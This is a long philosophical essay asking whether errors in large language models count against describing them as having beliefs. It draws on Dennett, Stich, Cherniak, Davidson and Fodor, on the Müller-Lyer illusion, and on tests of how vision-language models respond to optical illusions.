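# Human illusions, slips and brain lesions as a reason to tolerate errors in belief descriptions of language models

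## Belief descriptions, leaks and the argument from human error

Belief ascription is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what others do by saying what they believe and want. For example, we might say that someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call a description of a system in terms of its beliefs, desires and intentions an intentional description. ("Intentional" here means that the states are about something, not that they are deliberate.) Such descriptions go wrong in places even for people. Someone who knows that two lines are equal in length can still see one as longer. People stumble when they try to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and a stroke can leave a patient unable to read a sentence she has just written. Hardly anyone concludes from these errors that people lack beliefs.

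Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have made belief descriptions contentious. Users and many researchers speak of what a model knows or wants, yet the models also fail in ways that would be bizarre in a person who had the same knowledge. Some critics take these failures as evidence that it was a mistake to describe the models as having beliefs. Others reply that humans also fail in odd ways and still have beliefs. The strength of this reply depends on what a belief description is for and what it means for one to fail.

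### Dennett's three stances

Much of the debate starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which distinguishes three strategies an opponent might use to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer.

Someone who takes the design stance towards a chess computer predicts its move by following the instructions in its program. The prediction comes true provided that nothing breaks. Most predictions about artefacts are of this kind. For example, a person can expect a match to light when she strikes it without knowing any chemistry. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the object's actual physical state and the laws of nature. One can foresee a malfunction ("it isn't plugged in") only from this stance, but predicting a whole chess game this way would be hopelessly laborious, though possible in principle.

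The intentional stance ignores both the program and the circuits. The opponent predicts the computer's move by asking which move would be most rational, given the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules of chess) and the information it has. This assumes that the machine functions as its designers meant it to and that the design is optimal. Either assumption may be false, and Dennett called the resulting predictions precarious. But he thought they were the best available against the strongest chess computers of 1971, which even their designers could no longer predict from the design stance. He did not think it mattered whether the machine really had beliefs, because the predictions would be the same if we called them belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots".

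Ten years later, Dennett (1981) set out the method in steps in *True Believers*. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate when the system's behaviour requires it. Dennett also made the bolder claim that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. Philosophers call such views interpretationism. Realists disagree, because they think a belief is an inner state that a system either has or lacks, whatever an observer finds useful to suppose.

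A predictor drops to a lower stance when the assumptions of the higher one fail. In Dennett's example, anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, but after someone has pumped it full of liquid helium, the prediction has to come from physics. Observers are slower to change stance with people. When a prediction about a man fails, they first revise their view of what he knew (he didn't hear, he doesn't speak English) or wanted, and only afterwards doubt his rationality. In Dennett's extreme case, an asylum attendant manages an obsessively contrary patient by using the pattern of his responses, which is in effect the design stance.

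He also saw that a sound intentional prediction can fail because of design weaknesses and lapses, which produce what he called "short-circuit falsifications". Nobody could foresee these from the intentional stance. His prediction about arithmetic allows for a few. He predicted that if a thousand American mathematicians are asked for seven times five, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five, and the rest may mishear, refuse to cooperate or make a slip of the tongue. (A slip is an action that departs from a sound intention.) The philosopher Stephen Stich attacked him over whether a theory that presupposes rationality can do more than set such cases aside.

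### What a leak is

Software engineers call such failures leaks, a term popularized by Joel Spolsky's essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002). An abstraction in programming is a simplified picture of a system that lets its user ignore the details underneath. Spolsky's example is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. TCP provides reliable delivery, meaning that messages arrive intact, even though it runs on IP, which doesn't guarantee this. Programmers can usually ignore IP, but when an overloaded network lets only some packets through, everything becomes very slow, and the simplified picture doesn't explain why. Spolsky's law is that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

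An intentional description is an abstraction in this sense. It leaks where it mispredicts what the system does and only a lower-level account, from the design or the physical stance, explains the behavior. Many failures are not leaks. If a chess computer loses to a grandmaster because it cannot look far enough ahead, anyone who describes it as wanting to win but seeing only six moves deep would expect the loss. If it plays into an opening trap missing from its library, it is ignorant of the trap, and the description only needs to drop one belief. False beliefs need not be leaks either. In Dennett's account, a false belief requires a special story that consists mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man is wrong about something because Jones told him so, and he rightly believes that Jones is clever and had no wish to deceive him.

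Now suppose that the computer is a rook ahead in an easy position and gives away its queen because two positions happen to share a slot in its memory table. No sensible assignment of goals and information makes that move reasonable. The move is a leak, which we explain by how the program works.

The border between leaks and what a belief description can cover is not sharp. Observers who learn of a leak can often add it to the description as a peculiar limit on what the system notices, and it then no longer surprises them. But Dennett observed that each admitted imperfection makes intentional prediction more cumbersome, because beliefs, desires and actions no longer fit together as they should, and the predictor eventually works from the design stance. A description with a few special clauses still describes a believer, but with hundreds of them it is hard to say what the word "belief" contributes.

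Dennett's 1969 book *Content and Consciousness* distinguishes the personal level from the subpersonal level. The personal level concerns the whole person, who sees, believes and acts, and the subpersonal level concerns the mechanisms inside the person. A leak is behaviour that can't be fully explained at the personal level. Having subpersonal causes is not enough to make behaviour a leak, because all behaviour has them.

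### Language models, and the objection from mechanism

A language model is a neural network that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. This first phase, called pre-training, produces a network that can continue almost any kind of text. The network writes by producing one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. In post-training, developers train it further, partly on human preferences among its answers, until it responds as a helpful assistant. Users then interact with the Assistant, a persona distinct from the network that produces its words. According to the "persona selection model" of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), post-training elicits and refines one of the many characters that the network learned to simulate.

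Claims about what "the model" believes are ambiguous, because "the model" could mean a single chat or the underlying predictor. Eleni Angelou argued in *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (2024) that Dennett's intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining what language models do. In a follow-up, *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* (2025), she conceded that she had assumed she was applying it to a single chat but had never spelled this out.

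Many sceptics think that the mechanism shows language models have no beliefs, since a system that only predicts the next token can be explained without them. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) makes two points against this. First, "predicting the next token" covers many tasks, and predicting the token that follows an unfinished sum is doing arithmetic. Second, an explanation at one level does not automatically rule out an explanation at another, just as neurophysiology does not show that people have no psychology. Shevlin, who co-wrote that paper, adds in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) that belief and desire are "shallow" concepts, which depend little on how a system works inside, while "deep" concepts depend on it more.

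These replies seem right, but the mechanism still matters for the comparison with humans. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) argues that human psychological terms for model failures obscure how next-token prediction produces them. If researchers call an invented citation a "hallucination", the label may account for some of its apparent likeness to a human error.

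### The robustness strategy

A stronger case against model beliefs starts from behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues call it the robustness strategy, and set it out in three steps:

1. If a model has a certain cognitive capability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability suffices.
2. The model fails at some task of that type.
3. So we should lower our confidence that it has the capability, because the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

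One comparison is with a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor will start to wonder whether he cheated or memorised answers to questions she had reused. Sceptics have reasoned in this way about language models' theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe, because models passed standard tests of it and then failed when experimenters made small changes to the stories.

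Step 3 is an inference to the best explanation, so it fails if another explanation accounts for the error equally well and is compatible with the model having the capability. The usual alternative relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion under given limits. For example, tired speakers with a perfect command of grammar produce garbled sentences. Chat models became well known for miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues trace the error to tokens. A model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, which makes the failure more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

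The distinction is easy to abuse, since a defender could attribute every failure to performance. The strawberry explanation is respectable because it predicts trouble with spelling and letter counts but no particular trouble with sums or syllogisms. A defence that names no specific limit, or names one only after each new failure, does not refute step 3.

### The argument from human error

Grzankowski and colleagues' second reply appeals to human error. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge that two things together are more probable than one of them alone, which is impossible. Psychologists infer that people use a shortcut in certain problems, not that they are incapable of judging such probabilities. Some model failures may be of the same sort, and if so they provide little evidence about whether the model can reason.

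1. Humans leak: some of what people do escapes the best intentional description of them and yields only to a lower-level explanation.
2. Humans nevertheless have beliefs, and intentional descriptions of them are apt.
3. So leaking does not by itself disqualify a system from such a description.
4. Language models leak.
5. So the leaks of a language model do not by themselves disqualify it.

The weak conclusion, line 5, is hard to reject. Everyone accepts the second premise except the few philosophers who reject belief talk even for people, and one counterexample refutes the principle that whatever leaks has no beliefs. But few careful sceptics hold that principle. Under the robustness strategy, a failure only lowers confidence, though many failures can lower it a great deal. Grzankowski and colleagues urge caution about isolated failures, but they grant that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern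 of errors would be strong evidence against a capability.

The weak conclusion also gives no reason to ascribe beliefs to models. That reason has to come from the description's success elsewhere, which has now been measured to some extent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently framed questions to a range of models about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is lying in the party game Werewolf, and how social science experiments turned out. They inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the actual answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse. All the problems had a yes-or-no unknown, and such problems are a small part of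 what people use models for, but on them ascribing beliefs to the highly capable models helped predict their answers. Smolin and Wilder also remark that the incoherence critics find in models, such as contradictory choices under different framings, occurs in humans.

People who defend attributing beliefs to language models often want to make a stronger claim than line 5: that a model's errors should count against it no more than ours count against us. This claim needs another premise.

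6. The leaks of language models do no more damage to an intentional description than human leaks do.
7. So whoever tolerates the human leaks should tolerate the models' leaks as well.

Line 7 is the strong conclusion. Nothing in the first five lines supports premise 6, which compares human errors with those of language models. How much premise 6 matters also depends on why we tolerate the human leaks. On Dennett's view, predictive success is what justifies ascribing beliefs to people and machines alike, so the comparison depends on how much the errors matter to whoever is making the predictions. A realist can say that we forgive human errors because we have other grounds for thinking that people have beliefs: each of us knows that we have them ourselves, and other people are built like us. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that we have less evidence in the case of a chatbot. If the realist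 is right, we have less reason to tolerate a chatbot's leaks than a person's, even when the leaks are equal.

Even on Dennett's terms, premise 6 faces three challenges. First, models may leak so much more often than people that the description is no longer useful. One reader of Angelou's 2024 post similarly objected that the "shocking gaps" in models' understanding still made them less predictable than animals, though Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the gaps narrow as models improve. Second, human errors tend to fall into a few stable kinds that anyone can learn to expect, whereas a model's error may depend on a detail of wording that no one would think relevant. Third, an attacker may be able to make a model fail on demand by searching for or computing adversarial inputs, which are inputs chosen to make a system err.

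## How belief ascription makes room for mistakes

To judge whether a model's errors undermine a belief description more than human errors do, it helps to know why human errors undermine one so little. These errors are awkward for Dennett's theory, because he predicts what people will do by assuming that they are rational, and many of their errors come from bad reasoning. Stephen Stich raised this problem in detail, and the dispute produced several accounts of how someone can make mistakes and still have beliefs.

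### Why Dennett assumed rationality

Dennett offered three rough principles for working out what a system believes, what it wants and what it will do. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay that first appeared in 1981, quotes them before attacking the idea behind them:

1. Its beliefs are those it ought to have, given what it can perceive, what it needs to know and its past. In general, then, they are true and relevant to its life.
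2. It wants what it ought to want, given its biological needs and the most workable ways of meeting them. An evolved creature wants to survive and procreate, and so wants food, security and health.
3. It will do what it would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires to do.

Dennett argued that ascribing beliefs requires assuming rationality. Suppose a mouse can see a cat at the left-hand hole and cheese at the right-hand one. We expect it to go right. We predict this by ascribing to the mouse the beliefs that there is a cat on the left and that, if there is, it had better not go left. We also have to assume that it will draw the conclusion from these beliefs. Otherwise we could not rule out its doing something utterly stupid, and the beliefs we ascribed would predict nothing.

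It is hard to ascribe beliefs to someone whose reasoning fails. If a man sincerely asserts two things that contradict each other, we can keep assuming he is rational and tell him he can't mean what he is saying. Or we can take his word for it, since people are normally the best authority on their own beliefs, and ascribe an irrational set of beliefs to him. Dennett thought neither option was stable and concluded that there is "no coherent Intentional description of such an impasse". To predict what the man will do, we have to stop talking about belief and look at how he is built.

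In practice Dennett allowed some latitude. We still ascribe beliefs to a mouse after tricking it into a stupid one. We say that a newly hatched duckling "believes" that the first moving thing it sees is its mother, though we keep the quotation marks because the behaviour is so inflexible. But he refused to write this latitude into the concept of belief. He compared doing so to adding an Official Tolerance Rule to chess, under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves would count as legal. If a population of poor players made three illegal moves a game and never noticed, we would say that they break the ordinary rules of chess, not that they play a different game in which three illegal moves are allowed.

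This comparison implies a larger concession than Dennett seems to have wanted to make. The poor players are still playing chess, and we can say so without first fixing a value for *k*. Likewise, someone who contradicts himself has broken a norm that applies to believers, but that is no reason to think he isn't a believer.

### Stich's cases

Stich objected that if only ideally rational systems have beliefs, we can no longer say many ordinary things about one another. In one example, an astronaut sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a dangerous spin. Perhaps the on-board computer was down and he made a mistake working out the setting by hand. Or perhaps he could see an asteroid through the window, knew that its gravity was pulling on the craft and forgot to allow for it. Neither explanation is paradoxical, but neither could be true of an ideally rational system, because such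 a system doesn't miscalculate or overlook what it knows.

We also ascribe desires that are irrational or hard to justify. Smith wants chocolate and buys a bar, though he knows that a taste will give him a week of painful hives. We say that Brown wants a spider for his collection when he spends his holiday hunting for one in the Nevada desert, even though he dislikes hot weather. Smith's desire is irrational. Brown's is harmless, but it is hard to see why he *ought* to have it.

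Stich describes a neighbourhood boy who gives the wrong change at his lemonade stand, a case that Dennett later took up. According to Dennett, when a prediction about someone fails, we first revise our view of what that person knows or wants. Stich says he would first assume that the boy is not yet very good at doing sums in his head, rather than that the boy thinks quarters are worth only 23 cents or wants to cheat a customer out of two cents.

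Psychologists have studied such failures in experiments. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, describes a puzzle that Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird gave to 128 university students. They showed the students four cards, each with one half masked, and asked which masks had to be removed to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The correct choices are the masks on the card showing a circle on its left half and the card showing no circle on its right half. Five students got it right. When the experimenters uncovered a card that broke the rule, many students who had not asked to see it agreed that the rule was false but still insisted that they hadn't needed to see it.

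These people understand the question, and some of them vigorously defend a wrong answer to it. Stich thought it obvious that they believe the wrong answer. As Stich reconstructs Dennett's view, no experiment could show that people reason irrationally, because anyone who reasons invalidly has no beliefs, and since reasoning is a way of getting new beliefs, he isn't reasoning either. Stich took this as a good reason to reject the view.

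Performance on the puzzle also depends on what the rule is about. When it concerned sealed envelopes and the stamps on them, 22 of 24 people solved the puzzle. In 1971, Dennett imagined a creature that reasoned in a similar way, following a basic rule of inference on some subjects but not others. He said that we could drop the inference rule from our description of the creature and list the subjects on which it reasons correctly. He presented this as a stage on the way down to the design stance. Descriptions of real people seem to need such a list too, at least for some rules, and psychologists still describe people as believing things.

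Stich also looked at how we assign blame. In his example, Oscar is an engineer whose job is to halt any factory operation that might cause an explosion. One day there is an explosion. Oscar's data logically entailed an equation that every competent safety engineer recognises as a sign of trouble, but nobody knew this at the time, because the entailment depends on a theorem that a Cambridge professor proved six months later. Oscar therefore has an excellent defence, but it works only if a person can believe something without believing everything that follows from it.

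Otto has a humbler job at the same sort of plant. He must memorise a few instructions, one of which is to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. We would suspect that he was asleep, hadn't learned the instructions, or had some sinister motive. Suppose he denies all this. He says that he was alert, noticed the flashing light and remembered his instruction perfectly well, yet the thought of evacuating the plant never entered his head. Nobody would accept this excuse, and it is hard even to understand.

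### The hard line and the soft line

Stich found two ways of handling these cases in Dennett's writings, and complained that Dennett often seemed to endorse both. On what Stich called the hard line, belief requires ideal rationality, and everyday talk that ascribes contradictions or bad reasoning to people is nearly incoherent. The cases of the astronaut and the boy are already evidence against this view, because we can describe them in everyday talk without difficulty.

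Stich denied that natural selection favours creatures with true beliefs, a claim that a defender of the hard line might use to argue that real people are close to the ideal. Selection favours beliefs that help their owner survive and reproduce, and false ones sometimes do. For example, rats that fall ill after eating food with a distinctive flavour will later avoid that flavour, even if the real cause was radiation that an experimenter gave them up to 12 hours after the meal. Stich suspected that wild rats also blame food for many illnesses it didn't cause. Avoiding a harmless food does a rat little harm, but going back to a poisonous one may kill it. A way of reasoning can also be invalid even if it gives the right answer in most circumstances.

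Dennett could close the gap by defining as rational whatever natural selection has favoured. But then we could no longer use logic and decision theory to work out what a creature ought to believe. We'd have to study its body, history and habitat first, which the intentional stance was supposed to make unnecessary.

On the soft line, the theorist starts from the ideal system and describes imperfect ones, with specified deficiencies of memory or reasoning. Experiments then show which description best fits a particular person or species. Stich thought this clearly preferable and close to his own view, but he objected to two ideas that Dennett would still be keeping, one of which was that beliefs are only a convenience for prediction. Dennett had admitted that we would be shaken to learn that some "people" were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich pointed out that the puppets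 would be as predictable as ever, so something besides predictability must matter to us.

Stich also criticized the ideal of what someone ought to believe. He thought we barely know what it means to ask whether Descartes ought to have believed his theory of vortices, or whether a frog ought to believe, when a fly passes to its right, that there is an insect there or merely that there is food. If so, there is no general standard for measuring how far anyone falls short.

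He proposed that we ascribe beliefs to others by comparing them with ourselves. To say that someone believes it is raining is, roughly, to say that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "it is raining" and mean it. The similarity depends partly on the state's effects, including the inferences the person is liable to draw. Since we make mistakes ourselves, a person who makes the same ones is similar enough to us to be described as having the belief.

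### Dennett's reply

In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett rejected the choice between the two lines. He denied that rationality means perfect consistency or believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. He said he used "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, and declined to tie it permanently to any formal theory.

He also returned to the lemonade stand, where a glass costs 12 cents and the boy gives 11 cents change from a quarter. If the customer points this out, we expect the boy to be surprised, blush, apologise and hand over two more cents. We expect surprise because we think he believed he had given the right change, the blush because we think he doesn't want to cheat anyone, and the apology because we think he knows the sum is easy. These are all good predictions, and we make them from his beliefs and desires.

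The error itself is harder to describe. He may have thought that 12 from 25 leaves 11, or that a dime and a penny make 13 cents, or he may have lost his place halfway through. Dennett held that there may be no fact about which of these false beliefs he had, and that to explain the lapse properly we have to examine the workings of his mind.

Stich is right that we ordinarily say "He's bad at sums" about a whole person, alongside what he believes and wants, without feeling that we have abandoned belief talk. But from that remark we can predict only that the boy will sometimes give wrong change, not when or by how much. Dennett is right that those details call for a lower-level account. In the vocabulary of leaks, the boy's poor arithmetic is part of his intentional description, while a particular wrong sum is a leak.

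Both philosophers still attribute beliefs to the boy, but for different reasons. Dennett does so because beliefs and desires predict nearly everything the boy does, including what he does when he learns of his mistake. Stich does so because any of us could have made the same mistake. A language model might meet Dennett's condition but not Stich's, since it could be predictable in this way and still make mistakes that none of us would.

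### Minimal rationality and the background of sense

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak defended a version of the middle position in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). He argued that a believer need not draw every useful conclusion from its beliefs, but must draw some and must sometimes remove contradictions. A creature that never did either would have no beliefs. No finite mind can be perfectly rational. For instance, a complete truth table for testing whether 100 independent statements are consistent has 2<sup>100</sup> rows, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a machine that checked a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish.

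One weakness of Cherniak's conditions is that "some" could mean very few, though he can reply that many useful concepts have vague limits. His point that interpreters rely on a rough idea of which inferences people find easy is more important for machines. We excuse Oscar and blame Otto because we know that proving a new theorem is hard and connecting a red light with an instruction about red lights is easy. The order of difficulty may be quite different for a language model, as the miscounted letters in "strawberry" suggest. An interpreter who assumes the human order will then be baffled by the model's errors and surprised by some of its successes.

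The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that we can make sense of a person's errors only if he is right about much else. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he asked how clear we are that some of the ancients believed the earth was flat. Our earth is a large, cool, solid body that circles a hot star, and someone who believed none of this may not have been wrong about the earth at all. We can say that he was only because he shared many other beliefs with us, such as that he was standing on it. If he shared too few of them, nothing would make his false belief a belief about the earth.

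Davidson applied the same thought to irrationality. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) he borrowed a case from Freud. A man trips on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip on it. On the way home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off his tram, goes back and puts it where he found it. His reason for going back is the danger to passers-by, but Davidson supposes he also thinks that, all things considered, it isn't worth the trouble. The man is irrational because he acts against his own judgment. Davidson explained this by supposing that a mind has partly separate parts, each fairly rational, so that a desire in one can cause something in another without being a reason for it. Even this description of an irrational act consists almost entirely of sensible beliefs and desires.

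Davidson's view helps the argument from human error because it doesn't count a mistake against someone's having beliefs merely for being strange. The mistake counts against them to the extent that it stops the person's other thoughts and actions from making sense. He wrote in *Mental Events* (1970) that total confusion is unthinkable because too much confusion leaves a person nothing to be confused about, and not because our imagination fails us.

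### Errors we cannot imagine making

Stich thought that Dennett misjudged the lemonade boy case by concentrating on unfamiliar failings. He agreed with Dennett that when someone makes a mistake we can't readily imagine making, we begin to wonder whether he has beliefs or desires we hadn't expected. When someone makes enormous numbers of mistakes and ends up with many bizarre beliefs, we become reluctant to ascribe beliefs to him at all. (How many mistakes are too many has to be measured, and how strange they are is a separate problem.) In 1985 Stich argued more generally that belief talk easily accommodates errors we can imagine ourselves making, and that only errors we can't imagine making undermine it.

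Stich's account gives the argument from human error some support. It explains why people can make mistakes and still have beliefs, and the same explanation covers any system that errs as we do. On this account, if a model commits the conjunction fallacy, that counts no more against ascribing beliefs to it than against ascribing them to people who commit the same fallacy.

On Stich's account, we forgive human errors because they are like our own, and that reason doesn't cover a model's errors that no person would make. Line 5 of the argument, that leaks do not by themselves disqualify a model, is still safe, but the strong conclusion is not. If Stich is right, a defender has to show not only that models' leaks do no more damage than human leaks (premise 6), but also that the two kinds of error are alike.

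Whether a language model has beliefs probably doesn't depend on what we can imagine, because what we can imagine changes as we learn. Most people cannot picture themselves discussing a novel fluently and then miscounting the letters in a short word in front of them. Once they hear that the model receives the word in chunks, they can think of someone who knows a word only by ear and has to guess how to spell it. The explanation doesn't change the model, so if the model has beliefs afterward, it had them before.

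Dennett made a related point in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, that we can't imagine having another person's beliefs without some theory of how that person thinks. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask myself what I'll do when the wind blows, my answer will depend on how much I know about suspension bridges, and he thought that pretending to have someone else's beliefs is no different. So if an interpreter can't imagine having a person's beliefs, that may show only that the interpreter has the wrong theory.

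Dennett was also willing to ascribe beliefs to creatures quite unlike us. He imagined a planet whose inhabitants are very different from humans, and thought we could still predict their behavior from beliefs and desires without assuming that they share our foibles, provided that natural selection had shaped them. In another of his examples, retold by Stich, a woman called Mary is compared with two robots. Ruth has internal processes like Mary's. Sally does what Mary does but runs a different program, so her delays and errors may not match Mary's. Dennett held that Mary's beliefs and desires predict Sally's actions just as well as they predict Ruth's. On this view, a pattern of errors unlike ours matters only where it makes the predictions less accurate.

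The imaginability test also gives odd results when others apply it to us. Suppose that Martians find the puzzle of the masked cards trivial and can't imagine getting it wrong. To them, 123 of the 128 students made an unimaginable mistake, but it would be absurd for them to conclude that the students believed nothing about the cards.

Stich could accept much of this. He thought that belief ascriptions are vague and that the similarity they require depends on the purposes of the conversation, so a Martian and a human might reasonably describe the same student's beliefs differently. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), he argued that this dependence on the observer makes the everyday notion of belief unfit for science. Someone who wants to keep that notion in science needs a version of his test that doesn't depend on who is asking.

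On Stich's own theory, what makes a state the belief *that p* is partly the pattern of inferences around it, and when that pattern differs too much from ours, we have no comfortable way to say what the person believes. Whether the pattern differs is a fact about the person. Oscar's failure leaves the pattern intact, because the consequence he missed follows only by way of a theorem. Otto's failure removes an inference so close to the instruction that we no longer know what his "knowing" it amounts to. We can't imagine being Otto because his supposed knowledge doesn't do what such knowledge normally does.

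If this is right, strange errors can be harmless and familiar ones can be serious. Suppose a chat model acting as a medical adviser correctly states that a patient is allergic to penicillin, then recommends amoxicillin, which is a kind of penicillin. An interpreter should first look for a hidden explanation, as we do with Otto. Perhaps the model doesn't believe that amoxicillin is a penicillin. If it does believe this and still recommends amoxicillin in case after case, the mistake is a familiar one that a tired doctor might make once. But "it believes that the patient is allergic" would then predict hardly anything except that the model will say so. Now suppose instead that the model makes the mistake only when the patient's notes are in a table with the columns in an unusual order. No doctor who read the notes correctly would fail in that way, yet the belief would still predict what the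 model recommends on every other occasion.

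## Visual illusions and the beliefs that survive them

Some errors persist in part even after the person has discovered them. The best-known case is a figure that the German psychiatrist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It shows two horizontal lines of the same length. One has short fins at its ends that fold back over the line, like a double-headed arrow, and the other has fins that spread outwards. The line with the outward fins looks clearly longer.

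Psychologists measure the Müller-Lyer illusion by lengthening the arrow-headed line until the viewer says the two lines look equal. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits compared people from many societies. American students needed the arrow-headed line to be about a fifth longer, while San foragers from the Kalahari needed almost no adjustment. The size of the effect also depends on the angle and length of the fins.

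A viewer who is told that the two lines are equal, or measures them with a ruler, still sees the line with the outward fins as longer. Practice may weaken the illusion, since Charles Judd reported in 1902 that it shrank in people who judged the figure over and over.

### Fodor's closed modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this persistence showed how the mind is organised. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he separated input systems, such as vision and speech recognition, from the central systems that settle what a person believes. Input systems are modules. They work quickly and involuntarily, and they are "informationally encapsulated", which means they can use only their own limited store of information, not everything the person knows. The ruler's result is in the central systems, where vision can't use it, so the lines still look unequal even though the person believes they are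 equal.

Fodor thought this arrangement was useful, because a creature that saw only what it already believed would be slow to notice a predator it wasn't expecting.

Paul Churchland objected in 1988 that experience can reshape vision, since people who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adapt to them over days or weeks. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich made a similar argument from the San results in 2006. If where people grow up changes how strongly they see the illusion, they argued, then experience can change vision over a lifetime. Fodor could accept this, because slow retraining is compatible with his claim that vision can't use a belief at the moment a person acquires it. The San results may also have another explanation. Tapan Gandhi and colleagues reported in 2015 that children in India who had been blind from birth with cataracts saw the illusion as soon as surgeons restored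 their sight, which is hard to explain if seeing it takes years of looking at a particular kind of environment.

A better objection is that the illusion shows only that one belief doesn't affect vision, while Fodor's claim is about beliefs in general. Some psychologists have reported that what people know or want changes what they see, for example that a hill looks steeper to someone wearing a heavy backpack. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed many such reports in 2016 and argued that the results had other causes, such as participants guessing what the experimenter hoped to find. The dispute continues, but both sides accept that knowing about the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't make it go away.

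### Illusions as inference from expectation

On a rival account, which goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, seeing is a kind of unconscious inference. The image on the retina is never enough to determine what is out there, so the visual system combines it with expectations from past experience. In 2015, people disagreed about whether a dress in a photograph was blue and black or white and gold. Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* reports scientists' explanation that the two groups made different assumptions about the light falling on the fabric. The psychologist Richard Gregory applied the idea to the Müller-Lyer figure. On his explanation, outward fins look like the far corner of a room and arrowheads look like the near corner of a building. The two lines make images of the same size, so the visual system infers that the one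 that seems further away must be longer.

A made-up example shows how the weighting works. Suppose both lines are 100 millimetres long and the eye measures each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 millimetres. Suppose also that, in past experience, lines with outward fins were usually about 120 millimetres long and arrow-headed lines about 80, each with a standard deviation of 10. The best estimate is an average of the measurement and the expectation, each weighted by one divided by the square of its error. The errors are equal here, so the estimates are halfway between, at 110 and 90 millimetres, and the line with outward fins looks 22 per cent longer. If a better view cuts the measurement error to 5 millimetres, the measurement gets four times the weight of the expectation. The estimates become 104 and 96, and the illusion shrinks to about 8 per cent.

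If the visual system could include the reading from a ruler accurate to one millimetre in the average, the estimates would be 100.2 and 99.8 millimetres and nobody would see a difference. People do see one, so the inference account also needs a barrier between what the person has just learned and the expectations that vision uses. The two accounts are therefore closer than they first seem. Fodor himself thought perception involved inference, but from a restricted set of premises.

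Critics of the inference account complain that a theorist can usually find some expectation to fit an illusion after the fact. Gregory's appeal to corners doesn't explain why the Müller-Lyer effect remains when circles replace the fins. Some illusions also go against expectation. When two boxes weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, although people expect it to be lighter.

### Why the viewer is still a believer

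Someone who sees the figure for the first time and says that one line is longer has an ordinary false belief. She has good evidence for it and gives it up when she measures the lines. She then believes that they are equal, says so, and bets on it. If she has to cut a strip of wood to match each line, she cuts two strips of the same length. This behavior follows from her new belief together with ordinary desires.

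Her belief doesn't predict that one line will go on looking longer to her. Explaining that requires an account of how vision works, so in the vocabulary of this topic it is a leak. But the leak is very small, because it affects what she says about how the lines look and perhaps a guess she makes without thinking. We can cover nearly all of it by adding one clause to the description, saying that lines with outward fins look longer to her.

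We have separate words for how things look to people and what they believe, so we don't need to describe the look as a second belief. If we did, she would believe both that the lines are equal and that they aren't, which is the sort of contradiction that Dennett thought no intentional description could handle. Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that how things seem to someone in perception doesn't depend on whether she believes they are that way, and illusions are the clearest evidence for this.

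Suppose a carpenter measures two boards, announces that they are equal, and then saws a piece off one because it looks too long. If he did this every time, we would start to doubt that he believed his measurement. The illusion doesn't make us doubt the viewer's belief that the lines are equal, because her knowledge controls what she does. Her knowledge also depends on the lines themselves, so if someone redrew the figure with one line longer, she would measure again and change her mind.

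### Whether models know better

Vision-language models are language models that also take images as input. In informal tests described in Scientific American, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos found that an early one, GPT-4V, often named the colours a person would see instead of the colours of the pixels. For example, it called sashimi pink in a photograph he had covered with a blue filter. He had made the picture himself, so the model could not have learned the answer from a caption. It may therefore have relied on something like an expectation about colour.

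For famous illusions, however, a model may have read the answer many times. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested this by removing the trick from ten well-known figures. In his version of the Müller-Lyer figure, one line really was much longer, and his version of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit showed only a duck. He gave eight models the original figures, the altered versions and simpler control pictures, with plain questions such as which line was longer. The three strongest models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, described most of the altered pictures and some of the controls as illusions. The other five did poorly on all three kinds of picture.

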